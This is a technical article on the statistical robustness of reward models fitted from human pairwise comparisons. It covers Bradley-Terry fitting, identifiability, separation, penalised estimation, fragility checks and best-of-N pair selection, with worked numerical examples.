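# Robustness of Reward Models Fitted from Human Pairwise Comparisons

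## How pairwise comparisons become reward weights

A reward model is a function, fitted to human judgements, that gives each option a score called its reward. The options are often two answers that a language model has written to the same question, though economists fit the same kind of model to choices between fishing sites or commuting routes. People usually pick one of two options rather than supply scores, and a statistical procedure estimates the scores that best explain many such choices. If the reward is a weighted sum of measured qualities, the weights determine how much of one quality is worth giving up for another. A reward model is robust to the extent that these weights, and the decisions based on them, would stay the same if people had compared other pairs or made a few different choices.

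Reward models matter most today in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the procedure that turns a raw language model into an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual steps. Developers first train the model to imitate good answers, then collect comparisons and fit a reward model to them, and finally adjust the language model to produce answers with a high reward. An error in the reward weights therefore affects the assistant's behaviour. Developers ask for comparisons because judging two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one, but the judgements still cost money, especially when each needs an expert. Researchers therefore disagree about which pairs to spend the money on. Some favour strongly contrasting pairs, some favour close calls, and others would calculate the best set of pairs. A fourth group thinks the quality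 of the human judgements matters more than the choice of pairs.

### From attributes to a probability

Suppose that someone scores an assistant's answers from 0 to 1 on two attributes, accuracy and brevity. An answer is then a pair of numbers x = (x₁, x₂), and a linear reward multiplies each by a trade-off weight and adds up:

r = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Let the true weights be 4 for accuracy and 2 for brevity. A fully accurate but rambling answer, (1, 0), earns 4, and a terse, wrong one, (0, 1), earns 2. The trade-off rate is 4/2 = 2, so one unit of accuracy makes up for two units of brevity. (The figures for this example, here and later, are own calculations from the formulas; no study reports them.)

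Now put two answers side by side and write d for the difference between their attributes, first answer minus second. The reward gap is w·d. The Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank competitors from the results of their matches, turns the gap into the probability that a person prefers the first answer:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·d))

This is the logistic function. It equals one half at a gap of zero and flattens out towards 1 as the gap grows. Three pairs recur in what follows:

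| Difference d (accuracy, brevity) | The first answer is ... | Reward gap | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | better on both attributes | 6 | 0.998 |
| (1, −1) | accurate but long, against wrong but short | 2 | 0.881 |
| (0.5, −1) | somewhat more accurate, much longer | 0 | 0.5 |

The pair (1, 1) is a dominance pair, meaning that one answer is better on every attribute, so hardly anyone will choose the other. The pair (0.5, −1) is a close choice because an advantage of half a unit in accuracy exactly offsets a disadvantage of one unit in brevity.

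*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions that explains the randomness and yields the formula. Each answer has a fixed true reward. Each annotator adds a personal bias to each answer's reward and picks the answer with the larger total. Across annotators, the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution. (If the difference is normally distributed instead, the result is Thurstone's 1927 model.) Under these assumptions, p = 0.881 means that about 88 in 100 annotators would choose the accurate answer. The same formula also fits a single person whose choices vary, and the two cases can't be told apart from the comparisons without a record of who made each one.

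### Fitting the weights

In practice the weights are unknown and the answers are known. Write y = 1 if the person chose the first option and y = 0 otherwise. For any candidate weights the model gives a probability to each answer that people actually gave, and the fit chooses the weights that make the whole set of answers most probable. In logarithms, it maximises

ℓ(w) = Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

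with one term per comparison. This is ordinary logistic regression, with the attribute differences as the explanatory variables and no constant term.

Suppose 100 people judge the pair (1, −1) and 88 choose the accurate answer, while another 100 judge (0.5, −1) and split evenly. A share of 88% corresponds to a reward gap of log(88/12) = 1.99, so w₁ − w₂ = 1.99. An even split corresponds to a gap of zero, so 0.5w₁ = w₂. The solution is w₁ = 3.98 and w₂ = 1.99, close to the true values. When there are more kinds of pair than attributes, usually no weights match every share exactly. The fitted weights are then a compromise that makes the sum of (y − p)d zero, so that prediction errors in opposite directions cancel.

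Bradley and Terry originally gave each competitor its own strength, without using attributes. This works when competitors meet often, as in a public chatbot arena cited by Sun and colleagues, where 130 language models went through more than 1.7 million comparisons, or over 26,000 per model. In reward modelling, an answer typically appears in only one comparison, so N answers come with about N/2 comparisons, but estimating N separate strengths takes a number of comparisons that grows at least as fast as N log N. The developer also wants scores for answers that nobody has judged yet. Attributes solve both problems because a comparison between two answers informs the score of every other answer with the same attributes. Springall proposed this regression version of the model in 1973. However, every score then depends on the same few weights, so an error in one weight affects them all.

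### What the answers can determine

Only the difference between two rewards enters the formula. Adding 10 to the reward of every answer changes no probability, so a linear reward needs no constant term. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on unseen pairs, its calibration and its downstream effects, and warns against reading the raw score as an absolute utility.

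The overall size of the weights is harder to interpret. Suppose the probability of a choice depends on w·d/τ, where the "temperature" τ is higher when people choose more erratically. Weights of (4, 2) at temperature 1 and weights of (8, 4) at temperature 2 then predict exactly the same choices, so they cannot be distinguished by any number of comparisons. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) illustrates the size of the effect with a pair that a person labels correctly 90% of the time. Doubling the temperature lowers that rate to 75%, as would halving the difference in quality between the two options. In the running example, doubling the temperature lowers the probability for the pair (1, −1) from 0.881 to 0.731 and for the dominance pair from 0.998 to 0.953, while the close call stays at 0.5. Given enough of these noisier answers, an analyst who assumes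 a temperature of 1 would recover weights of (2, 1) instead of (4, 2).

The trade-off rate is 2 either way. *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models* (Hess and Train, 2017) attributes the pattern to factors the model leaves out. The more a person's choices depend on unmeasured factors, the more erratic they look to the analyst, and the smaller the coefficients on all the measured attributes. Since utility has no natural unit, the analyst can write this as more noise or as smaller weights. The two are the same model, and the ratios between the weights do not change. *Experimental measurement of preferences in health care using best-worst scaling (BWS)* makes the same point about health economics surveys, where a change of scale multiplies all of a person's weights by one number.

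Analysts therefore fix the scale by convention. Most commonly, they set it to 1 and report the resulting weights. Bierlaire cautions in *Note on the scale parameter* that the scale still exists even when the data cannot identify it, and that this matters when someone applies the model in a new setting. For example, a reward model fitted to hurried annotators will overpredict how often careful annotators choose the lower-reward option, even if both groups have the same preferences. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) instead requires non-negative weights that sum to 1 and lets the temperature account for the overall scale. Under that rule, the example's weights become (2/3, 1/3), with a temperature of 1/6. When several annotators contribute, *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) gives each a reliability score, from 0 for one who labels at random to 1 for a perfect annotator. This approach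 also needs a rule to fix the scale, because the choices depend only on the product of reliability and reward difference.

Even the trade-off rate can be recovered only from suitable pairs. Suppose the attribute difference in every comparison is (1, −1). The answers then determine only that w₁ − w₂ = 2. Weights of (4, 2) fit, but so do (12, 10), with a trade-off rate of 1.2, and (2, 0), under which brevity is worthless. More answers to the same question only make the estimate of w₁ − w₂ more precise. *The Missing Coefficients* states that, in general, the attribute differences in the comparisons must span the full attribute space, meaning that any change in the weights changes at least one reward gap. In the example, two pairs are enough if their attribute differences are not multiples of each other.

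### Two meanings of "maximally contrasting"

Advice to show people strongly contrasting pairs is ambiguous because two answers can contrast in their attributes or in their reward. Much of the disagreement about which pairs to choose comes from this ambiguity. The attribute contrast is the length of d, which measures how far apart the answers are on accuracy and brevity together. The reward gap is w·d.

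The pairs (1, 1) and (1, −1) both span the full range of each scale and have the same attribute contrast, √2 or about 1.41, but their reward gaps are 6 and 2. The close call (0.5, −1) has an attribute contrast of 1.12, which is not much smaller, and no reward gap. The pairs differ in direction: the two advantages add up in (1, 1) but offset each other in (1, −1) and (0.5, −1). Only pairs with offsetting advantages require a person to decide how much brevity a gain in accuracy is worth.

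*Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) compares eight rules for choosing pairs, including one for each meaning. Its "maximum difference" rule picks the pairs with the largest gap in estimated reward, which the paper describes as exploring the reward space and not the space of attributes. Another rule spreads out the attribute differences and ignores the predicted rewards. These rules can select quite different pairs from the same pool. Anyone can compute the attribute contrast before collecting any answers, but the result depends on the units. Stretching the brevity scale to run from 0 to 10, for example, makes pairs that differ in brevity look farther apart. The reward gap requires weights, which the comparisons are supposed to supply, so in practice it comes from a provisional fit.

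### The information matrix

How much does one comparison tell us about the weights? Statistics has a standard answer, the Fisher information matrix, which for this model is

I = Σ p(1 − p) d dᵀ

summed over the comparisons. The product d dᵀ is a small square table, one row and one column per attribute, that records which combination of weights the pair bears on. For d = (1, −1) its entries are 1 and −1 in the first row, −1 and 1 in the second, and the combination is w₁ − w₂. The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of the answer. It peaks at 0.25 for an even split and shrinks towards zero as the answer becomes a foregone conclusion: 0.105 for the pair (1, −1), and 0.0025 for the dominance pair (1, 1).

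Both factors have to be reasonably large for a comparison to be informative. Two nearly identical responses produce an even split but a d close to zero, so comparing them provides almost no information. The dominance pair has a long d but a predictable answer. Shen and colleagues compare this to a chess match between the world champion and a novice, which reveals little about the strength of either. On this measure, one answer about (1, −1) carries about 43 times as much information as one about (1, 1), although the attribute differences are the same size. However, the two answers depend on different combinations of weights, so one cannot simply replace the other.

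The inverse of the matrix approximates the variance of the fitted weights, and the approximation improves as comparisons accumulate. Take again 100 answers to (1, −1) and 100 to (0.5, −1), with the true weights:

I ≈ [ 16.7, −23.0 ; −23.0, 35.5 ]

I⁻¹ ≈ [ 0.54, 0.35 ; 0.35, 0.26 ]

The diagonal of the inverse holds the variances of the two weights. Their square roots are the standard errors, about 0.74 for the accuracy weight of 4 and 0.51 for the brevity weight of 2. The off-diagonal entry, 0.35, is the covariance of the errors and gives a correlation of 0.94, so a sample that overestimates one weight will nearly always overestimate the other. This error is mostly in the overall scale, which cancels in the ratio of the weights. That ratio, the trade-off rate, is 2 with a standard error of about 0.20, or 10%, compared with 18% for the accuracy weight and 25% for the brevity weight.

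The same inverse also gives the variance of the predicted reward gap for a new pair with difference d, which is dᵀI⁻¹d. In the example, the predicted gap of 6 for the pair (1, 1), which none of the 200 people saw, has a standard error of 1.2.

All this is a large-sample approximation, and it can fail badly when answers are few or lopsided. Under separation, where some weights explain every answer without error, the best-fitting weights are infinite. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) relies on a finite-sample guarantee that bounds the error of a predicted gap by a multiple of √(dᵀI⁻¹d) for pairs fixed in advance. But the guarantee applies only when data are plentiful, which in the two-pair example means about 4,900 answers to (1, −1) and 2,000 to (0.5, −1) at 95% confidence. The approximation is probably usable with far fewer answers, but the guarantee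 doesn't cover those cases.

Using this matrix to plan comparisons is also circular, because it contains p, which depends on the true weights that the comparisons are meant to estimate. Planners have to use the current estimate instead. Several criteria for choosing pairs are based on this matrix, so they all have this problem.

### From two attributes to thousands

Reward models for language models do not usually work with named attributes such as accuracy. Developers take a pretrained language model, remove its output layer and put in its place a "head" that returns a single number. The rest of the network, the backbone, converts a question and an answer into a long list of numbers called an embedding. With a linear head, the reward is a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates:

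r = w·φ

where φ is the embedding. If the developers freeze the backbone and train only the head, φ never changes, and each of its coordinates plays the part that accuracy and brevity play in the example. The differences between embeddings take the place of d. The likelihood, the problem of scale and the information matrix all carry over without alteration.

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, built a system at Google DeepMind around this fact. They trained a version of Gemma, a small language model, on comparisons from many raters so that it learned a shared set of features. They then froze the features and fitted new weights for each new user, which they say "comes down to logistic regression". They interpret each weight as how much a person values one criterion, though nobody had to name the criterion and the raters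 might not have been able to.

Most developers also train the backbone, so the attributes change while the weights are being fitted. Shen and colleagues handle this by treating the last layer as the linear case when they choose pairs, then retraining the whole reward network after collecting the answers. They conjecture that this works because the embeddings of large models are already nearly linear in the reward. They acknowledge that it depends on the embeddings containing the relevant information.

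The biggest change is the number of weights. Liu and colleagues count 768 embedding coordinates in the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 in LLaMA 7B and 12,288 in GPT-3. Each comparison adds information about only one combination of weights. With 4,096 coordinates, fewer than 4,096 comparisons always give no information about some combinations, just as a survey that asked only about (1, −1) left the trade-off rate undetermined. Those combinations are usually settled by a penalty on large weights or, in Bayesian terms, a prior belief that the weights are small.

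## How much fitted weights move when comparisons are few

In the running example, the trade-off rate had a standard error of 0.20 after 200 comparisons. Take only 50 instead, 25 on the pair (1, −1) and 25 on the close call (0.5, −1). With the true weights of 4 and 2, the information matrix and its inverse are

I ≈ [ 4.19, −5.75 ; −5.75, 8.87 ]

I⁻¹ ≈ [ 2.16, 1.40 ; 1.40, 1.02 ]

The standard errors are therefore 1.47 for the accuracy weight and 1.01 for the brevity weight. For the trade-off rate, suppose the fit misses the two weights by small amounts e₁ and e₂. The ratio w₁/w₂ then shifts by about e₁/w₂ − w₁e₂/w₂², which here is 0.5e₁ − e₂. The variance of that shift is

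0.25 × 2.16 − 2 × 0.5 × 1.40 + 1.02 ≈ 0.16

and its square root, 0.40, is the approximate standard error of the rate.

There is a shortcut. The expression 0.5e₁ − e₂ is also the error in the reward gap of the close call, so the variance comes from the 25 close-call answers alone: 1/(25 × 0.25) = 0.16. The answers to (1, −1) still matter, because they fix the scale that converts a lopsided split on the close call into a change in the rate. The same steps for other sample sizes give the following standard errors (own calculations), with half the comparisons on each pair:

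| Comparisons | Accuracy weight (true value 4) | Brevity weight (true value 2) | Trade-off rate (true value 2) | Chance that the best-fitting weights are infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.33 | 1.60 | 0.63 | 28% |
| 50 | 1.47 | 1.01 | 0.40 | 4% |
| 200 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.20 | under 0.001% |

Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. With 20 comparisons, a 95% interval for the weight of accuracy relative to brevity runs from roughly 0.8 to 3.2, so brevity could matter more than accuracy.

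In a survey this small, a single answer can change the fitted weights a lot. Suppose nine of ten people prefer the accurate answer in (1, −1) and the close call splits five to five. The fitted rate is then exactly 2. If one person switches sides on the close call, the rate becomes 2.59 or 1.73, depending on the direction, and people do sometimes switch when asked again. Chance can even reverse the sign of a weight. In about 8% of surveys with 20 comparisons, it makes the fitted brevity weight negative, although everyone in the example likes brevity.

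### When the best-fitting weights are infinite

The last column of the table concerns separation, which the standard errors do not account for. *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models* (Kosmidis and Firth, 2018) restates Albert and Anderson's 1984 definitions. Under complete separation, some set of weights gives the chosen option the higher reward in every comparison. Under quasi-complete separation, the chosen option's reward is never lower, but some pairs tie. At least one best-fitting weight is infinite in these two cases and in no others. Under complete separation, for example, doubling the separating weights always makes every answer more probable, so no finite set of weights fits best.

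In the running example, this happens when all ten people prefer the accurate answer in (1, −1), which has a probability of 28%. Both weights then grow without limit, while their ratio converges to a value determined by the choice of pairs. People gave mixed answers on the close call, so its gap must stay finite. As the weights grow, that is possible only if the ratio of the accuracy weight to the brevity weight approaches 2. The fit would return this ratio even if the true one were 1.5.

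Software may give no sign that an estimate is infinite. Kosmidis and Firth fitted a Bradley-Terry model to 262 basketball games from the start of an NBA season in which the Philadelphia 76ers had lost all 17 of theirs. The team's estimated strength relative to the San Antonio Spurs should have been minus infinity, but the standard routine in R gave −19.24 with a standard error of 845 and no warning. Taken at face value, those numbers would suggest that the data show no difference between a team with no wins in 17 games and one with 13 wins. *Bounded-memory adjusted scores estimation in generalized linear models with large data sets* (2023) calls such finite estimates artefacts and notes that linear programs can detect separation before the model is fitted. Large data sets can also produce infinite estimates, and the paper reports some in a data set with about 5.5 million observations and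 37 explanatory variables.

A model with more attributes needs more comparisons, because each extra attribute gives the fit another way to explain an awkward answer. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The phase transition for the existence of the maximum likelihood estimate*, calculated how many answers are needed to avoid separation when the attributes follow a normal distribution and both attributes and answers are numerous. If people answer by coin toss, separation is almost certain with fewer than two answers per attribute and almost never occurs with more. Stronger preferences raise this threshold, because predictable answers include fewer of the surprises that rule out extreme weights. The threshold is the same for models without a constant term, such as the one here. For a linear head on 4,096 embedding coordinates, the coin-toss threshold would be 8,192 comparisons, and real preferences would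 need more. This is only a rough guide, because embeddings don't follow a normal distribution.

Separation often occurs when a model is fitted to one person's survey answers. In *Using Firth's method for model estimation and market segmentation* (2019), Kessels, Jones and Goos asked 448 people to choose among pay packages that differed in salary, bonus, vacation and flexible hours. Each person made 12 choices from sets of three, and the model had eight weights. When the model was fitted to each person separately, separation occurred for 386 people (86%). Pooling everyone's answers eliminated it. In simulations with the same attributes, the rate of separation depended on the choice sets as well as the number of answers. With six respondents making 12 two-way choices each, separation occurred in 42.4% of data sets when the choice sets were designed on the assumption that people were indifferent,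 and in 1.7% when they were designed using prior information about people's preferences.

Personalised assistants face the same shortage of data per person. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, estimated how much 1,396 people valued features such as length and formatting. They used ratings of answers rather than pairwise choices, so separation in the strict sense doesn't arise. But with a median of six conversations per person, they describe the individual weights as "estimated poorly". Personal information improved predictions of held-out choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of the whole group improved them by 1.11 points.

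### What a penalty contributes

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the log-likelihood so that very large weights no longer give the highest value. A ridge penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, (λ/2)(w₁² + w₂²) in the example, and corresponds to a normal prior centred on zero with variance 1/λ. Firth's correction instead adds half the logarithm of the determinant of the information matrix. Kosmidis and Firth prove that this determinant falls to zero as weights go to infinity, so the corrected estimates are always finite, provided that the attribute differences span the full space. Ordinary logistic regression tends to exaggerate weights in small samples, and the correction also removes the leading part of this bias. Its drawback is that it pulls the fitted odds for every pair towards even.

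One can think of these penalties as invented answers added to the real ones. When there are as many kinds of pair as weights, Firth's correction amounts to adding half an answer to each side of each kind. *Conjugate priors and bias reduction for logistic regression models* (2022) similarly shows that, under another prior, the penalised fit is identical to an ordinary fit on adjusted answers. The invented answers hardly matter when there are thousands of real ones, but they can decide the result when there are only 20.

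Take the separated case again, with ten out of ten for the accurate answer in (1, −1) and five out of ten in (0.5, −1). The same 20 answers give these weights (own calculations):

| Fit | Accuracy weight | Brevity weight | Trade-off rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | infinite | infinite | tends to 2 |
| Firth's correction | 6.09 | 3.04 | 2.00 |
| Ridge, λ = 0.01 | 7.69 | 3.75 | 2.05 |
| Ridge, λ = 0.1 | 3.77 | 1.46 | 2.58 |
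| Ridge, λ = 1 | 1.14 | −0.21 | none (brevity counts as a fault) |

The strongest penalty reverses the sign of the brevity weight. This happens because a ridge penalty pulls the fit toward small weights, and the smallest weights that favour the accurate answer in (1, −1) are positive for accuracy and negative for brevity. The close call should prevent this, but with ten answers it is too weak. An analyst who didn't know that the true weights were 4 and 2 might think a prior variance of 1 was harmless.

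A prior can also help. Kessels and colleagues compared Firth's correction with a hierarchical model, which assumes that individuals' weights come from one normal distribution. The weights it fits for a person who gave 12 answers therefore partly reflect other people's preferences. The hierarchical model predicted 67–70% of held-out choices correctly, compared with 61–67% for the Firth fits and 61% for a single set of weights for everybody. But in simulations of two equal groups with different tastes, the hierarchical model put all respondents into one group in 21 of 96 scenarios, which the Firth fits never did.

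### REMOR's nine weights from 130 comparisons

Taechoyotin and Acuna (2025) met these problems in *REMOR* while training a language model to write peer reviews. They scored each review on nine aspects. Eight measured the share of sentences devoted to one kind of content, such as criticism, praise or suggestions. The ninth was a METEOR score, which measures how much the review's wording overlaps with the manuscript's. The researchers fitted a weight for each aspect to 130 human judgements of which of two reviews was better overall.

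An ordinary Bradley-Terry fit gave negative weights to five of the nine aspects, including criticism and the use of examples. The authors considered this "not qualitatively sensible". They tried a version that models ties and requires positive weights, and an optimisation version with and without an L1 penalty (a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights). Some of the unadjusted results are below. F1 measures how well the fit predicted held-out judgements, where 1 is perfect. The ratios are my own calculations.

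| Fit | Criticism | Importance | Suggestions | Overlap | Overlap ÷ suggestions | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry (logistic regression) | −0.20 | −0.14 | 0.54 | 1.21 | 2.2 | 0.43 |
| With ties, positive weights | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 19.09 | 58 | 0.55 |
| Optimisation, no L1 penalty | 0.79 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 2.27 | 7.6 | 0.36 |
| Optimisation, L1 penalty | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 1.55 | 7.0 | 0.39 |

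Suggestions and overlap with the manuscript have positive weights in every fit, but nearly all the other weights differ between fits. Criticism has a negative weight in the first row, zero weight in the second, and the largest weight after overlap in the last two. Taechoyotin and Acuna chose the second fit because it predicted best, and concluded that people don't favour criticism in reviews. The data support that conclusion only weakly. A weight of zero under a sign constraint can mean that the unconstrained estimate was negative, and neither a zero weight nor a negative estimate shows that people are indifferent to criticism. The optimisation fits also give comments on presentation a negative weight, although the method as described does not allow negative weights.

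Separation probably didn't cause the unexpected signs, since there were 130 comparisons for nine weights, or over 14 per weight, and no fit predicted the answers well. Ordinary sampling error is enough to produce such signs, as in the running example, and overlapping aspects would increase that error.

Rescaling the weights also changed the trade-off rates, without any new evidence. The researchers applied min-max scaling, which subtracts the lowest weight from every weight and divides by the range, and then made the weights add up to nine. Only the subtraction changes the ratios between weights. In the Bradley-Terry fit, the weight on criticism went from −0.20 to 0.66, and the ratio of overlap to suggestions fell from 2.2 to 1.5. In the fit used for training, overlap received 8.67 of the nine points, and the researchers blame this for the long, repetitive reviews that the trained model wrote.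 They acknowledge that the weights rest on "a relatively small sample of votes".

### Two votes out of 57,477

Large data sets can also be fragile, depending on the conclusion. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, asked how few votes one has to delete to change the top of a language-model ranking. They studied Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models, and several similar collections. Trying every possible set of deletions would take far too long, so they used an approximation. For weights fitted to attributes, it says that deleting one comparison changes the weights by about

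−I⁻¹d(y − p)

An answer has the most influence when it is surprising, as measured by y − p, and when few other comparisons cover the same combination of weights, which makes I⁻¹d large. Huang and colleagues calculated each vote's effect on the score difference between two closely ranked models, picked the votes that did most to keep the leader ahead, deleted them together and refitted the scores.

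The refit is essential because the approximation can be far off. Suppose that 22 of 25 people prefer the accurate answer in (1, −1), so the fitted gap is 1.99. Deleting one of the three dissenters raises the gap to 2.40, while the approximation gives 2.33. Deleting all three makes the gap infinite, because nobody disagrees any more, but the approximation gives about 3. Huang and colleagues report a reversal only if it appears in the exact refit, so every reported reversal is certain. The method can miss others, particularly when several votes matter jointly but none stands out alone, so failing to find a reversal does not prove robustness.

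In Chatbot Arena, deleting 2 of 57,477 votes (0.003%) made the top two models swap places. In both votes, a leading model had lost to one ranked far below it. In MT-bench, a smaller set with expert judges and 80 designed questions, the same change took 92 deletions out of 3,355 (2.74%). The authors suggest that better judges and questions explain the difference. Close scores at the top of the Arena explain at least part of it, since changing the leader took 38 deletions after they removed all of the second-placed model's games.

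These results concern one score per model, not weights on attributes. The 0.003% figure doesn't carry over to weights, because it reflects how close the top two scores happened to be, and swapping two nearly equal models is a small error. The method can still be used, since scores and weights are both fitted by logistic regression and only the explanatory variables differ. The number of comparisons alone is also not enough to judge how fragile a conclusion about weights is. For a reward model, the conclusions to worry about are the sign of a weight near zero and the order of two weights of similar size.

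### Checking a fitted reward model

A bootstrap is the most common check. The analyst draws a new sample of the same size from the comparisons, with replacement, refits the weights, and repeats this many times. The middle 95% of the results gives an interval for each weight and, more usefully, for each ratio of weights. Related judgements should be resampled together, because treating them as independent usually makes the intervals too narrow. *Video2World* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents that build interactive worlds from videos, fitted a Bradley-Terry model to 243 judgements, three on each of 81 comparisons. It drew 2,000 bootstrap samples of whole source videos, keeping all the judgements about each video together.

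If only one of 20 answers prevents separation, about a third of the bootstrap samples will omit it and produce infinite weights. Discarding those samples would hide the instability, so the analyst should count them. A penalty on the weights keeps them finite, but the bootstrap interval then partly reflects the penalty.

Deleting influential answers tests whether the result depends on a few particular answers, whereas the bootstrap estimates how much it would vary with another random sample. The two can give different results. When Huang and colleagues deleted 1% of the Arena votes at random, the leader kept its place in 77 of 100 trials, even though deleting two chosen votes was enough to remove it. With a few hundred comparisons and a handful of attributes, an analyst can skip the approximation and refit the model without each answer in turn. Reading the most influential answers is then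 worthwhile, because some will be slips and others will be the only evidence about an unusual trade-off. Deleting that evidence would make the weights worse, even though the fit would look tidier.

The easiest check is to fit the model several ways, with different penalties and with and without sign constraints, and compare the signs and ratios of the weights before any rescaling. The signs come first because a ratio means little if the weight in its denominator could be zero. If a ratio changes as the penalty gets stronger, as it did in the 20-answer example, the comparisons do not determine it. Agreement among the fits is weaker evidence than disagreement, because they all use the same answers and the same sampling error could affect them all.

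## The case for strongly contrasting pairs

In the 20-answer survey, one person switching sides on the close comparison moved the fitted trade-off rate from 2 to either 2.59 or 1.73. Advocates of strongly contrasting pairs would avoid this by asking people to compare options with a large reward gap, so that almost everyone answers the same way every time.

If choosing the lower-reward answer counts as a labelling error, the Bradley-Terry model predicts very few errors when the gap in reward is wide. Annotators should also tire less, since they can reject a bad answer without having to trade slightly better accuracy against slightly better brevity. Both expectations are reasonable, but the main studies in favour of contrasting pairs used models as labellers, so they did not test either expectation on people.

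Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) also make a statistical argument in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* They define the margin as the gap between two options under the reward being learned. The fitted reward orders the options correctly whenever its error in estimating that gap is smaller than the margin. For example, an error of 1.5 can reverse a gap of 1 but not a gap of 6. In a simulation with 16 items, they compared a reward with a version that kept the same order but spaced the scores evenly, which makes the smallest margin as large as possible. Models trained on the evenly spaced version ordered more pairs correctly, especially when comparisons were few, and improved most on pairs whose original margins were smallest.

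The margins in this argument are those on the pairs the model is later used to compare, which may differ from the pairs shown to annotators. Showing annotators pairs with wide gaps therefore helps only if it also widens the margins of the reward being learned, as one popular way of choosing pairs does.

### Taking the best and worst of N answers

A developer can produce wide gaps without knowing the weights. A language model writes N answers to the same prompt, and a judge picks the best and the worst to form a pair. Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) introduced this selection method in *West-of-N* as a way to improve reward models. They first trained a preference model on existing comparisons, then used it to compare new answers in a tournament and added the resulting pairs, labeled by the model itself, to the training data. Extreme pairs suit this self-training because a partly trained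 model is less likely to misrank them than two middling answers. On three data sets, Pace and colleagues report gains comparable to those from collecting more human comparisons, and larger than those from two other methods of generating synthetic preferences. This is good evidence for extreme pairs as a source of labels that require no new human comparisons, but weaker evidence about which pairs to show people.

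In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) worked out what a Bradley-Terry fit learns from these pairs. Let F be the share of the language model's possible answers that score no higher than a given answer. That answer is the best of N if none of the other N − 1 draws beats it, and the worst if all of them do. To keep the algebra simple, suppose that the best answer comes from one batch of N and the worst from another. The fitted reward of an answer is then the logarithm of how much more often it appears as a best answer than as a worst one. When no single answer is common, this works out as

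r = (N − 1) log[F / (1 − F)] + constant

For an answer that beats 90% of the others and one that beats 50%, the learned gap is 2.2 for N = 2 and 33 for N = 16 (own calculations). The gap grows linearly with N, so an error large enough to reverse the pair at N = 2 may be harmless at N = 16. The formula always rises with F, so the order is right in both cases, but the size of the gap reflects the selection procedure. Taken literally, a gap of 33 would mean that people choose the worse answer about once in 200 trillion comparisons. A reward model trained this way can rank answers, but its scores do not give realistic choice probabilities.

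In practice, both answers come from the same batch, so the chosen one always has the higher reward and no comparison contradicts the true order. Separation therefore occurs even with unlimited data, and the fit has no finite optimum. Pukdee and colleagues restore a finite optimum by bounding the rewards. They prove that, as N grows, the gaps learned under this bound approach those from the two-batch case, which have the right order.

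For best-versus-worst data, the theorem's bound on the remaining difference shrinks by a constant factor with each extra candidate. That factor depends on how often the language model writes its best and worst answers. If each has a 1% chance, the factor is 0.99, and 16 candidates only reduce the bound to 85% of its starting value (own calculation). A particular free-text answer is usually far less likely than that, so the theorem guarantees little for practical numbers of candidates, and the case for strongly contrasting pairs has to rest on experiments.

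### What a larger N costs

A larger N reduces the variety of the comparisons, and middling answers hardly appear. If a prompt has only a few possible answers, best-versus-worst pairs converge to a single comparison between the best answer and the worst.

Pukdee and colleagues measure this loss through connectivity, or how well the compared pairs cover the differences on which the model will later be tested. Take two candidate rewards f and g, and write Δf and Δg for the gaps they assign to a pair. Connectivity is

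λ = min over f, g of E_train[(Δf − Δg)²] / E_test[(Δf − Δg)²]

where E is an average over the training pairs or the test pairs. If λ is near zero, two rewards can agree on nearly every pair that annotators saw and still disagree on the test pairs. With a linear reward and suitably scaled attributes, λ is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix of the attribute differences, which means that it measures the combination of weights that the comparisons cover least.

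The minimum connectivity that the theory guarantees falls exponentially with N. Connectivity (λ) also fell in the experiments, but it need not fall as fast as the guaranteed minimum, because the paper's upper bounds contain terms that do not shrink with N. In the paper's bound on accuracy, which covers best answers paired with independently drawn ones, the part due to estimation error is proportional to 1/(N²λ). A larger N reduces that part as long as λ falls more slowly than 1/N². It also shrinks as comparisons accumulate, so a wide margin helps most when comparisons are scarce. The researchers therefore recommend a large N when labels are the limiting factor and a small N when labels are cheap.

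Their earlier paper also tested the effect of making the rejected option easier or harder to reject. Both extremes lowered connectivity. Low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. In another simulation, choosing the rejected options to maximise connectivity helped when the margins were already large, but not when they were small.

### Experiments with different values of N

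Pukdee and colleagues first tested the advice on synthetic data with 16 items, pairing the best of N with an independently drawn item. With few comparisons, larger values of N gave higher accuracy. From about 8,192 comparisons, N = 2 matched or beat all larger values, and at 131,072 its lead over N = 8 reached 10 percent. The test pairs were spread evenly over all items, which maximizes the harm from losing middling comparisons.

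The second experiment used prompts from UltraFeedback, a broad collection of preference data about following instructions, helpfulness and honesty. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote the answers, and the researchers trained a linear head on the same model's frozen embeddings. Training on 2,048 comparisons with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as training on 8,192 with N = 2. Best-versus-worst pairs also did better than best-versus-random pairs when comparisons were few, and about equally well when they were plentiful. The smaller N caught up with the larger one but never overtook it. The researchers suggest that coverage matters less here because the test pairs are not spread evenly over all possible answers. A linear head also shares its weights across prompts, and the attribute differences vary from prompt to prompt even if each prompt contributes only one extreme pair.

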